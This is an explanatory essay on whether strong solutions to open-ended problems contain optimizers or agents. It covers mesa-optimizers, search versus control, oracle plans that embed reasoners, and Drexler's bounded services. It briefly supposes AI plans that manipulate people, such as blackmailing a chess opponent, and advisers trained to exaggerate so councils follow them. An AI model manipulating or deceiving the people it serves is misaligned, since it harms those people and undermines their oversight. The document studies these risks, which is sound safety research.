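# Do the best solutions to open-ended problems contain optimizers?

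## What counts as an optimizer inside a solution

An optimizer is a process that steers toward outcomes that score high on some objective. Examples include natural selection, a chess program, a thermostat and a company that tries to maximize its profit. Some AI safety researchers argue that the best solutions to hard, open-ended problems will themselves contain an optimizer, which keeps running while the solution is in use. This matters for one proposal for using powerful AI safely, in which the system only produces plans, designs or code and people carry them out. If the best plans have goal-pursuing parts, people could put an agent into the world by carrying them out, even though the AI system itself never acts.

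Suppose a river floods a town, and the council wants to keep the town dry. It could build a levee, a bank of earth that does nothing further once it is built and contains no optimizer. It could also install a program to run the sluice gates of a reservoir upstream. Every morning the program reads the rain forecast, compares several thousand schedules for opening the gates, and outputs the one with the lowest predicted water level in the town. This program contains an optimizer that runs for a few minutes each morning and then stops. Or the council could set up a flood authority, or hire an AI system for the same job, with a budget and an instruction to keep the town dry by whatever lawful means work. The authority is itself an optimizer, and it might build the levee, buy up the houses on the flood plain, or campaign for a tax to pay for both.

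### The claim and its neighbours

Let V(s) be the expected score of s, where s is any solution that someone could actually build. In the flood case, V(s) is the chance that the town stays dry. The strong form of the claim is that, for hard open-ended problems, every s with V(s) close to the maximum includes a process that optimizes at run time, meaning while the solution is operating rather than being designed. The weaker form is that most of the solutions that would work include such a process. One form can be true without the other. If ten thousand plans would keep the town dry and all but ten of them go through an ambitious authority, the weaker form is true even if the very best plan is a levee. The weaker form is the concern for someone who takes the first workable plan they find, while someone able to find the very best plan has more reason to worry about the strong form.

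The best-known statement is of the weaker kind. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth says that most of the plans that might work involve "consequentialism" (choosing actions for their expected results) and acquiring resources. He stresses that he is describing only the plans on the list, not an agent choosing among them.

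A solution can come from an optimizer without containing one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a human designer searched through possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself does no optimization. Likewise, knowing that an engineer compared designs for a levee doesn't tell us what is inside the levee.

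A separate question is whether an AI system has to be an agent to find a good solution. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Raemon's dialogue, says he wants to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task will be. This doesn't determine whether the plan itself contains an optimizer. A very agentic planner could recommend a plan without one, such as building a levee, and a system with no goals could print a plan that creates one, such as the founding charter of a flood authority.

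### Search and control

The word "optimizer" covers two rather different kinds of process, and Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues for keeping them apart. Selection, his term for what most people call search, generates candidates, scores them and returns the best one found. His example is simulated annealing, which tries one candidate after another (a setting of a neural network's weights, say), scores each, and eventually outputs one. The bad candidates it tries along the way use computing time but do no other harm.

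A controller acts on the world, observes the result and corrects itself, without needing to compare candidates. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only one path, each turn affects which later turns are available, and full feedback on the result comes too late to use.

The difference shows up when one measures how much optimization has occurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed measuring it by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues count this in bits, one for each time the process halves the space. A search that returns the best of 1,024 gate schedules has applied log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and anyone with the list and the scores can check this. For the missile, someone first has to decide which other paths it could have flown. Random fin movements give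 one baseline and unguided ballistic flight gives another, and nothing about the missile determines which is right.

Demski does not think he has a formal definition of the difference between search and control, and several candidates he considers fail. Perfect feedback does not separate them, because gradient descent (the standard algorithm for training neural networks) is a search that often works from noisy scores, while a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller. Whether earlier choices affect later options does not separate them either. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The player's choices don't change the machines, but Demski counts this as control because each pull wins or loses real money. In the definition he likes best, only the final result matters in search, while every step matters in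 control. But natural selection, which he regards as obviously a form of search, looks more like control by that definition. The border is fuzzy, though the central cases are clear enough.

Search and control can be combined in two ways. A chess program is a controller, because every move in the game counts, and it picks each move by searching. Engineers also often use search to find good controllers, for instance by training a robot's control network in a physics simulation. The difference matters a lot for the claim about solutions, because the chess program searches during the game, whereas the search that produced the robot's controller is over by the time the robot is at work.

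### A narrower definition

Hubinger and colleagues, whose paper prompted Demski's post, use a narrower definition. They count a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or policies for elements that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Behaviour alone never qualifies a system. They focus on machine learning, where gradient descent searches over possible models and may find one that runs its own search. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer; a plainer name is "learned optimizer". This is a special case of the claim about solutions, in which the trained model is the solution and the training task is the problem.

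The definition depends on a model's internals because behavior in training may not show whether the model is an optimizer. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hubinger explained that a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation. So can two models with different objectives. If every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, a model may learn to head for the exit or for the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behavior in those mazes.

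This definition leaves out some capable systems. Demski points out that it would exclude a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and computes its course by formula. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and say they are not "trying" to achieve anything. Demski sees a plant as a very complex thermostat that achieves complicated goals in complicated environments, and is reluctant to exclude it. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

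Three simple machines show where the definitions part:

- A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a stored target and switches the heating. It is a textbook controller, so Demski's broader usage includes it. It even represents its objective, but it compares no candidates, so it fails the 2019 test.
- Tic-tac-toe has a short set of rules for perfect play, and Hubinger and colleagues cite it as a task that gives training no reason to produce an optimizer. Now imagine a second program that searches the whole game tree and happens to make the same move in every position. Any definition based on behaviour has to treat the two programs alike, while the 2019 definition counts only the second as an optimizer.
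- A chess engine searches over moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move it finds. It counts as an optimizer on every definition here.

People disagree even about what "search" means. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates before returning the best, and treats it as a matter of degree. Wentworth, in the comments, uses it for any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, which would include a human engineer working at a desk. The post's author replies that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy, which is "not very search-like". Some arguments over whether strong solutions contain search are really about this definition, and the narrow sense is safer to use because it can be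 checked.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they examine both ways of testing for goals, watching behaviour and probing internal states, and conclude that neither measures goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, no test will cleanly separate systems that have goals from those that don't. It still makes sense to ask more modest questions about a solution, such as whether it compares candidates, halts, or changes with experience.

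### Five steps from object to agent

Those questions give a scale with five steps, sorted by what goes on inside a solution at run time.

| Step | What happens at run time | Flood example | Other example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: a fixed object or formula | A levee | A bottle cap |
| 1 | A fixed rule reacts to its inputs | A float that opens a spillway at a set water level | A thermostat; tic-tac-toe rules |
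| 2 | A search over a specified space runs and halts | The program that compares gate schedules | A chess engine choosing a move |
| 3 | A process learns from feedback | A gate controller that revises its model of the river after each flood | A bandit algorithm that shifts toward the slot machines that pay |
| 4 | An agent pursues a goal in the world | The flood authority | A company |

An agent (step 4) is an optimizer that chooses actions in the world to achieve a goal over many steps. People and companies are agents in this sense.

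The claim that the best solutions contain an optimizer therefore means something different at each step. At step 1 it is nearly trivial, because a thermostat is an optimizer in this broad sense and almost any task with varying inputs needs some rule that responds to them. The safety worry is mostly about step 4.

Evidence for step 2 is not evidence for step 4, because finding a search inside a solution does not show whether there is an agent around it. The gate program searches only gate schedules. With a thousand times the computing power, it would find somewhat better schedules, but it would never find the option of buying the flood plain. One commenter on Raemon's dialogue similarly argues that chess programs do what people want because programmers can describe the whole search space and confine the program to it. The reverse inference is stronger. Demski notes that the best way anyone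 knows to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them, so a strong agent will probably contain searches.

The steps describe a solution's structure, which is a poor guide to its strength or danger. The tic-tac-toe rules, for example, cannot be improved on. Demski thinks a controller with no internal search could still optimize powerfully for the wrong thing, though it would not do so by planning a betrayal.

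### What makes a problem open-ended

Ngo's comment on the cancer example shows why the kind of problem matters. He keeps the structure of Wentworth's argument but substitutes other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. Ngo says the argument clearly fails for chess, but he is willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy, so whether it holds must depend on something about the task. Another commenter suggests that it depends on the task's difficulty and its isolation from the real world. Ngo agrees but asks why the line should fall at any particular level.

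Three features do a reasonable job of picking out the problems at issue.

**The score depends on the outcome.** In a written discussion with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky described the relevant problems as searches for an input x that makes u(f(x)) high. Here x is the plan, f(x) is what the world does in response, and u scores the result. For the flood, f includes the river, the weather and the voters. A request to format a document involves no f, because u scores the document itself.

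Open-ended problems don't come with a complete list of possible actions, the way chess has a complete list of legal moves. Some of the best ways to keep a town dry, such as moving the town, may not occur to the people who made the request.

**Nobody can foresee the situations that will come up.** *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* describes pursuing distant targets in a "surprising world that keeps throwing wrenches into one's plans". The flood authority might run into a landslide, a bankrupt contractor or a new planning law. A chess opponent can also be surprising, but the rules determine in advance which positions can arise.

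All three come in degrees, and scientific work varies in how much of each it involves. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky put machine-checkable theorem-proving at the safer end and allowed that a superhuman prover might be possible without much agency. He put studying data that others had collected next, as possibly less dangerous than active science. He placed active science further from the safe end because the scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments, which means looking for set-ups whose consequences will distinguish the hypotheses.

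### Where the idea came from

In 2003 Wei Dai asked SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI, why humans don't faithfully serve their genes. Evolution shaped brains whose desires once led reliably to children, and then those brains invented birth control. In his repost, *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, he says the message went mostly unnoticed and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives the same probable date for an article of that name on Arbital, a site for explanatory essays. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* says that heavy optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer, a "daemon", as natural selection did with humans. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues replaced the word, which made people think of human-like creatures, with "mesa", from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". In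 all these versions the new optimizer appears in whatever is being optimized, such as a genome or a neural network. The 2021 discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky was more about what hard problems have in common, and in Raemon's 2022 dialogue Wentworth applied the idea to plans on a list.

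## The case that hard problems call for optimizers

Supporters of the claim give three independent arguments, based on a count of the plans that would work, the length a complete plan would need, and the kind of program that training tends to produce. Any of these could fail without weakening the other two, and they support different steps of the scale. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added an argument about how capable systems behave.

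### Counting the plans that work

Raemon wrote the 2022 dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* to work out what Yudkowsky meant when he said that consequentialism pervades optimization. In it, Wentworth starts from "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want the same things along the way, such as money, power and their own survival. He extends this idea to methods, arguing that choosing actions for their expected results is a simple and effective way to achieve almost anything, so whatever achieves goals efficiently will tend to resemble this method.

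Almost all the plans on Wentworth's list of possible cancer cures would fail. He expects most of the rest to involve a goal-pursuer that gathers resources, because large projects need them, and he expects most of these goal-pursuers to do so in ways that are bad for people. He reasons that it takes few bits to specify "do whatever leads to this result" but many to specify what humans care about. If respecting human values takes m extra bits, only about one in 2^m randomly written goal-pursuing plans will respect them. For m = 20 that is about one in a million, and 20 bits seems far too few for something as complicated as human values.

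Wentworth thinks the problem comes from how hard the search is, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI that makes the decisions. So he expects the same trouble from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. He says many people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding that about half are reasonable. Raemon considers reading the plans and throwing out the bad ones, but thinks the reader may not be able to tell which are bad, and may have to read a huge number before reaching a good one.

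Two commenters disagreed about how much the second difficulty matters. One argued that the rarity of good plans is not much of an obstacle, because finding one takes about 7 bits of selection if one plan in a hundred is good and about 33 if one in ten billion is. Training on human judgments of plans, they thought, could plausibly supply either. The other replied that if each plan takes ten hours to judge and one in 100 million is good, finding the first good example to train on would take about 100,000 years. The first commenter answered that judges can guide training before any plan succeeds, by saying which of two failures is closer to success. Researchers had already used comparisons like that to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

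The second commenter also worried that if an AI keeps proposing plans that contain a goal-pursuing agent, there is probably a structural reason, and selecting against such plans might make the AI much worse at the task. Strong plans without an agent might be systematically weaker, rather than just rare. We can't tell which is true by counting plans.

The count also depends on what kinds of plans are allowed. Another commenter imagines an oracle whose only output is a chemical mixture to inject into a cancer patient. A mixture of tiny robots that seize power, do a lot of research and eventually find a cure would qualify, but it would be very complicated, and a drug that attacks the tumor is presumably much simpler. If the oracle can instead propose anything a government could do, the plan could be a single sentence, such as "set up a rich institute and tell it to cure cancer." A similar example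 in the thread is a search, with unlimited computing power, for the smallest arrangement of atoms that works as a logic gate. Searching over arrangements of 100 atoms should be fine, but searching over very large arrangements could turn up a computer running an AI.

Wentworth's argument skips the earlier steps and goes directly to step 4, agents that acquire resources, but it works only if the space of plans is wide and agents are simple to describe in it. It mostly supports the weaker claim, which is about most working plans rather than the best one.

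One comment on chess comes closer to the strong form. Suppose an oracle ranks plans for beating a grandmaster purely by their chance of success. Good moves might get that chance very high, but the player could still have a heart attack or get overconfident. The commenter suggests that a better plan is to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so that he realizes someone knows about his affair and tries to lose. Gaining the last bit of probability means controlling more of the world. Ngo agrees that highly agentic systems would do better at such tasks, but denies that doing very well requires them.

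### Plans too large to write down

Soares makes a different argument in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Reality is so large and chaotic, he says, that a full plan would be too big to produce in advance. His example is a reasoner doing experiments in biology. A plan with no reasoner in it would have to include what to do after every possible result, then after every possible result of each follow-up experiment, and so on.

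To see how fast this grows, suppose a project has 20 experiments in sequence, and each can come out in 10 ways that matter. The plan needs one decision at the start, 10 after the first result, 100 after the second, and 10¹⁹ before the last experiment:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁹ = (10²⁰ − 1)/9 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹

A scientist who decides as the results come in makes 20 decisions. A full plan written in advance would need a decision for every possible sequence of results. Writing it would take a computer about 350 years at a billion decisions per second, or 350 billion years if each decision took one second of thought.

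Soares considers even one second very optimistic, because the right response to surprising evidence is often to rethink one's whole picture of the subject. Someone writing the plan in advance would have to do this for all the results that never happen, including those that would imply a different physics, whereas a reasoner only has to digest the results that occur. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is a short instruction that covers every branch, which is why Soares calls reasoners a way of compressing plans.

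He concludes that an oracle given a sufficiently hard problem can produce one of four outputs:

1. It reports that it found no plan.
2. It runs out of memory or time.
3. It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time.
4. It asks for observations as they come in, and each time returns only the next action, which people by default won't understand.

Soares says the first two are about as useful as a rock. In the third case, people have to make sure that the reasoner in the plan has the right goals, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by using an oracle. In the fourth, the oracle is the reasoner, and the word "oracle" makes people feel safer than they should. In the flood example, the third output might be a charter for a flood authority, and the fourth might be a program that the council consults every morning and obeys.

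The reasoner in the third output could be a person. "Hire good biologists and let them follow the evidence" is a plan of this kind, but people could think of it without an oracle. If the reasoner has to be a new AI, Soares doubts that the oracle would describe a tidy design with an obvious objective, because designing a mind like that seems harder than doing many dangerous things. He expects the first good enough reasoner to come from a much more active system, perhaps one that has learned from huge numbers of toy environments. An oracle could propose using that system, but the system's goals might be hard to identify or to separate from the rest of it.

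Soares's argument supports at least step 3, since something has to take in results and change what happens next. If the same process also picks the next experiment, it is an agent in the sense used here (step 4), although its actions may be limited to one laboratory. The agent doesn't have to pursue one fixed goal. Another commenter points out that an instruction to update the objective after each observation can be just as short as an instruction to update a plan. Someone who spends five minutes cleaning a kitchen will probably keep that goal, while someone who spends months looking for a new job may want something different by the end.

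If the argument works, it supports the strong form of the claim, because every good plan that is small enough to write down would contain a reasoner. But the argument works only if most histories call for their own decision. If each experiment had only two results that mattered, the full tree would have 2²⁰ − 1 decisions, about a million, and a computer could easily store it. The tree also shrinks whenever the same response works for many histories. How much it can shrink for a given problem is a mathematical question that Soares doesn't try to answer.

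He does say that his argument may not apply to curing cancer, the example everyone was discussing. It isn't obvious to him that this involves enough chaos, and he thinks "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error" might plausibly work. A laboratory that tested millions of compounds and kept the best one would be running a search, which might get no further than step 2. He is mainly concerned with "pivotal acts", meaning actions that would change humanity's strategic position with respect to AI. He knows of none that looks easy enough to do with a plan fixed in advance.

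### Could a book beat a chess champion?

Soares gave chess as a smaller example. He says an oracle can't tell a player at the start of the game which moves to make, because even chess has too many possible continuations, so the program has to keep running as the opponent moves. This started an argument about whether an oracle could write a normal-length book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

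One idea was to write instructions for beating a single opponent. A good coach might be able to do this for one game, and someone who could predict Carlsen perfectly would need only half a page to list the winning moves in order. But Carlsen's moves depend on factors such as his mood and his earlier games, and if he suspected a trick, he could play a few odd moves to depart from the list. The more serious proposal was to use lines in which the opponent's sensible replies are nearly forced, and to cover enough of these lines that Carlsen would probably follow one.

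A skeptical commenter tried to estimate whether this could work. Suppose the beginner can perfectly memorize 1,000 moves, at ten moves per page in a 100-page book. Even if each reply in a 40-move line is 98% predictable, Carlsen will follow the whole line only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Real openings are much less predictable. The commenter searched a database of games for a forcing opening and found a variation of the Nimzo-Indian Defence in which the six expected replies had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. Their product is 20%, and the resulting position may be slightly better for Carlsen. At the same rate, Carlsen would follow a 30-move line in about one game in 2,800.

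The commenter who had proposed forcing lines became convinced that they would not work. The remaining possibility was a book that teaches the beginner to play better. Human players already rely on concepts such as "pressure", and a perfect book might introduce a hundred more that are equally useful and easy to remember. The skeptic first thought the reader's learning speed would be the limit, but became more sympathetic after hearing about research on "machine teaching", which had found surprisingly large gains from well-chosen teaching material. The book's defender still concluded that the book would not be enough to beat Carlsen.

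A book of this kind improves the reader, who still has to search through the possible moves in each position. The only advice that would work with little or no search is a set of rules such as "capture toward the center" (step 1). A commenter who thought such rules were underrated still didn't expect a list written in one day to let a beginner beat a player rated 1200, who is far below master level.

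The skeptic argued that an oracle that fails at chess will probably fail in most areas people care about, because chess is much smaller and less chaotic. I think this is too quick, because chess also has an opponent who can read the plan and benefits from departing from it, and curing a disease does not.

Soares partly agreed with the people defending the book. He said he had oversimplified, that chess plans could plausibly be compressed somewhat without a full reasoner, and that people should look for pivotal acts that need only shallow reactions at run time, though he hadn't found one. He still argued that saying "my AI only generates plans" doesn't answer the safety question, because someone has to know what kind of thinking the plan involves and why it would lead to good outcomes.

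### What training selects for

Hubinger and colleagues study trained models, so in their argument the solution is the model itself. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits. Training can supply this optimization by tuning the model in advance, or the model can supply it by searching when it is given a particular case. They ask which of the two is more efficient.

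They answer with a toy model. An environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend. It costs f(x) of them to produce a model that can apply x bits of its own at run time, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. The total applied to each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest, subject to f(x) ≤ P. The first term shrinks as N grows, while the second does not, because a search at run time can be aimed entirely at the situation at hand.

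Suppose, for example, that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 (the paper doesn't specify either). With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 5, so advance tuning supplies 997.5 bits per situation and search adds only 5. With 1,000 kinds, advance tuning alone would give 10 bits each, while putting the whole budget into search would give 100. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to put the whole budget into search once there are 200 or more kinds of situation.

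Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, including that the situations have nothing in common. If a single trick works in half of them, training has to find it only once, and the advantage of search shrinks. It is also unclear how to count situations, since environments might look the same at a high level but differ completely in their details.

Their second reason is compression. Training tends to favor simple models, and a search procedure can be a short way to write down a complicated policy. In their example, a list of every turn in a maze gets longer as the maze does, while a general program for finding paths stays the same length. Training that strongly favors short programs might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

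The paper names several conditions that make a learned optimizer more or less likely:

| Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, branching situations | More likely | Search can work out an action for each new case |
| Complex behavior with a shared structure | More likely | A short search can replace a long list of answers |
| Tasks that involve modeling people | More likely | Machinery for reasoning about people's goals can also do optimization |
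| Narrow tasks | Less likely | Advance tuning has fewer cases to cover |
| Training that favors short descriptions | More likely | Search is a compact way to encode a policy |
| Training that penalizes running time | Less likely | It pays to compute heuristics beforehand |
| A model with memory between steps | More likely | The model has more time to compute |
| Search already built in by engineers | Less likely | The model gains less from learning its own |

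The third condition covers more tasks than it might seem to, because modeling people could help with any training data that people produced. It is also unclear whether training can find a search procedure at all, since gradient descent improves a model in small steps and a partly formed search procedure might not improve performance. According to the paper, finding a search procedure is easier with larger models and models with memory, because training can reach more algorithms.

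The authors are fairly cautious about how much this shows. For many models in 2019, developers used far more computing power for training than for running the model, which the paper says generally favors tuned heuristics over search. The authors expect learned optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and they offer theoretical considerations rather than examples.

Wentworth's version does not assume that search means listing and scoring whole plans. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he describes how someone plans a trip to the grocery store without comparing many complete plans. They start with the tightest constraint, a free slot in the calendar, then pick a store near where they will be, and remember that frozen food has to go straight home.

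Wentworth argues that a general search method is possible even though good search needs specialized heuristics, because there are general ways to produce those heuristics. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version and use the answer as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which roughly indicates where to look first. He also observes that heuristics often depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, finding a free slot first helps a very busy person plan a shopping trip, a workout or an evening at the movies.

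Wentworth thinks training favors a search procedure that works for many goals. One reason is that search breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a procedure that accepts any two endpoints can call itself on the parts. The other reason is that such a procedure can be compact, needing only a few of a neural network's parameters. The rest can then vary freely, so more settings of the network implement the procedure and training is more likely to find one.

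Both versions of the argument reach step 2. Wentworth says that planning is only part of general problem-solving, which also includes gathering information, carrying out plans and noticing when they need to change. But he expects a search that accepts any goal and so could be given a new one, unlike the program that compares gate schedules. The argument depends on the pressure toward short programs being stronger than the pressure toward fast ones. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimizer.

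### Success and wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that building AI systems that can do impressive things will tend to make those systems want things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that a system wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles, adapts when circumstances change and stays focused. They don't mean that it has human feelings. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a skeptical blog post about the book, calls this a subtle argument because it lets people reason about an AI as though it had preferences without claiming that it has desires of its own.

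In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also in the supplement, they ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through setbacks, planning its own experiments and deciding what it needs to learn. They think this is possible, because some simple drug might work and future AIs might have better intuitions about drugs than people do. They think cancer is more likely to need a deep understanding of human biology, though they are not sure. They are much more confident that an AI working on aging would have to be dogged, strategic and goal-oriented.

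Yudkowsky and Soares point to history. Some people give up at the first difficulty, they argue, but determined individuals and institutions drive humanity's success with large scientific and engineering problems, and they doubt that a mind with no tenacity could match that output. They also cite an incident in which OpenAI's o1 model behaved in what they describe as a driven way during a computer-security exercise, and they stress that it had been trained to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack. A single incident is weak evidence that drive generally comes with competence, but it shows that developers can get driven behavior on a task without training for it on that task.

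They expect commercial pressure to push in the same direction. Another page of the supplement, *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, says that some AI systems have acted a bit lazy and that the companies retrained them to push harder. *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that longer tasks require more initiative, and cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, showing exponential growth in the length of tasks that AIs can complete. METR's measurements don't directly measure initiative, so the link between task length and initiative is an inference.

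*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* argues that even training an AI only to predict things might not avoid this. Predicting a complicated world would probably require internal parts that steer, for instance by directing the system's attention to the most relevant parts of the problem. This steering is much weaker than running a flood authority, and on its own it gets no further than step 2.

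The main claim about wanting concerns step 4. Part of it is nearly true by definition, because Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behavior, and a system that keeps getting a result despite unforeseen obstacles is steering toward that result. The claim is also about the AI that solves the problem, rather than the solution. If a very driven AI discovered a drug for Alzheimer's disease, patients would still be taking a pill, which is at step 0. The argument applies to solutions only when they need the AI to keep running, as they would if the council used one to operate its flood defenses.

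## The case that strong solutions can do without them

People who reject the claim reject different parts of it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that solutions to large problems will be full of optimizers, some of them very powerful, but denies that any of them has to be an AI agent. Richard Ngo and others deny that strong performance requires much goal-pursuit. Drexler's objection depends on being able to divide up large tasks, but Ngo could still be right if they can't be divided.

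### Large tasks as bundles of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people already develop AI systems. Engineers build a system to do a particular job, such as translating text, then test it and replace it with a better one. Drexler calls these jobs services. Developing a new system is also a job, so AI can take over more of that work too, until people can get a system for almost any task on request. Drexler thinks this collection of services would amount to general intelligence without needing to be an agent itself, though it could make agents.

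Drexler thinks that when a system's job is limited, optimizing it harder makes it less capable in general, and so less dangerous. Many writers on AI risk assume the opposite. Off-task abilities use computing power, so strong optimization removes them. An efficient translation system won't be able to plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car can't carry a load of passengers.

This works only if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalizes the system's resource use and its side effects on people. Suppose the flood council's gate program earns one point for each centimeter it takes off a flood peak and loses one point for each hour of computing. An hour's search that lowers the peak by 30 centimeters scores 29, while a month's search (720 hours) that lowers it by 35 scores 35 − 720 = −685. Optimizing the program harder for this score makes it stop sooner. Without the penalty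 for computing, the month's search would score higher, and if the score also counted every future flood, taking over more computers might score higher too. Drexler accepts that optimization is risky when the objective is open-ended and using more resources carries almost no penalty.

His main example of a large task is engineering design, which he divides among several systems:

1. One system talks with the clients and turns their words and sketches into a rough concept.
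2. Another turns the concept into formal specifications, going back and forth over the objectives and constraints.
3. The core system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.
4. A shared library stores good designs so that later projects can build on them.

Other systems develop and upgrade these tools. In the flood case, the output might be drawings for a levee. The finished designs are screened and compared with rival designs before anyone builds them, and experience with designs already in use informs the next round.

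The third system is a search, which Drexler wants to be very strong. Most learning happens between versions, when developers pool experience from many uses and release an upgrade. No component has the job of improving itself or of making the world as a whole score well. Drexler points out that human engineers organize design in roughly the same way, and that a single agent doing all of it would have to perform the same subtasks internally, where people couldn't see them.

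Drexler also applies this to curing cancer. Soares had imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and listed things this instruction fails to rule out, including stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Drexler finds it hard to picture developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one system. The work includes modeling cells, running experiments, choosing between proposals and treating patients, and different systems could help with each. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on people, so he counts oversight as part of the task.

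Somebody still has to divide up the work and decide when to abandon a line of research. In Drexler's picture, people do this, with AI systems advising them. A research institute run by people is itself an agent (step 4 on the scale), so his solution to cancer still contains one. He removes the need for an AI agent with a broad goal of its own, and with it much of the safety worry, but the claim that the best solutions contain optimizers still partly holds. The division also works badly for customers who don't want a bounded objective, such as an investor who asks for as much money as possible by any lawful means.

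### Offering options to people

Drexler expects AI systems to take direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different, because quality matters more than speed and people have time to deliberate. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and leave the choice to someone else.

A planning service of this kind would not need to rank every outcome on a single scale. It could drop any plan that is worse than another in every respect and present the rest with their costs and risks. For example, it might show the council a cheap levee that would fail in a very large flood and an expensive plan to buy up the flood plain. People can also approve fast reactions in advance. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which includes very rapid counterstrikes but which planners have revised over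 decades.

This answers part of Soares's argument that a complete plan is too big to write down, because in Drexler's version nobody writes one. People revise the strategy as events unfold, so they supply the reasoning at run time. Drexler thinks surprises will rarely call for a new large-scale strategy faster than people can choose one. That is plausible for flood defenses but less clear for a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments a day, where waiting for a person to choose the next one could slow the work a lot.

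An adviser can still steer the people it advises. Drexler distinguishes two ways to score advice. Suppose a town will flood unless its council builds a levee, which would keep the town dry with 90% probability. An honest report persuades the council half the time, and an exaggerated one 95% of the time. If developers score the adviser on whether the town stays dry, the honest report gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% and the exaggerated one 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, so training favors exaggeration. If they score it on how well the levee would work *if the council built it*, both reports get 90% and exaggeration gains nothing.

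Drexler warns that developers may not always choose the second method, because competition for customers could favor advice that people find appealing, much as it favors unhealthy food and news that spreads whether or not it is true.

### The same argument about other tasks

Ngo objects to the form of Wentworth's argument about cancer cures. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he applies the same argument to nine tasks.

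| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly fails |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely fails |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company; cure cancer; found a ten-trillion-dollar company; take over the USA; solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Granted for the sake of discussion |

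The argument doesn't depend on any facts about cancer, so if it works for cancer, it should also work for chess. It doesn't, since ordinary chess programs beat grandmasters without gathering resources. The argument therefore needs another premise about which tasks require agents. The chess example doesn't show that cancer can also be handled without agents, and Ngo doesn't claim that it does.

Ngo argues that something much less agentic than people might beat them at medical research. People are poorly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily, and evolution selected them hard for agency. Someone watching evolution might have asked whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans hadn't, because their intelligence is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. Ngo hopes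 that the first AI systems to do groundbreaking science will instead be much better at science than at taking over the world. Another commenter objected that people may have cared more about other things. A fairer comparison would include histories in which solving the hypothesis was humanity's main goal.

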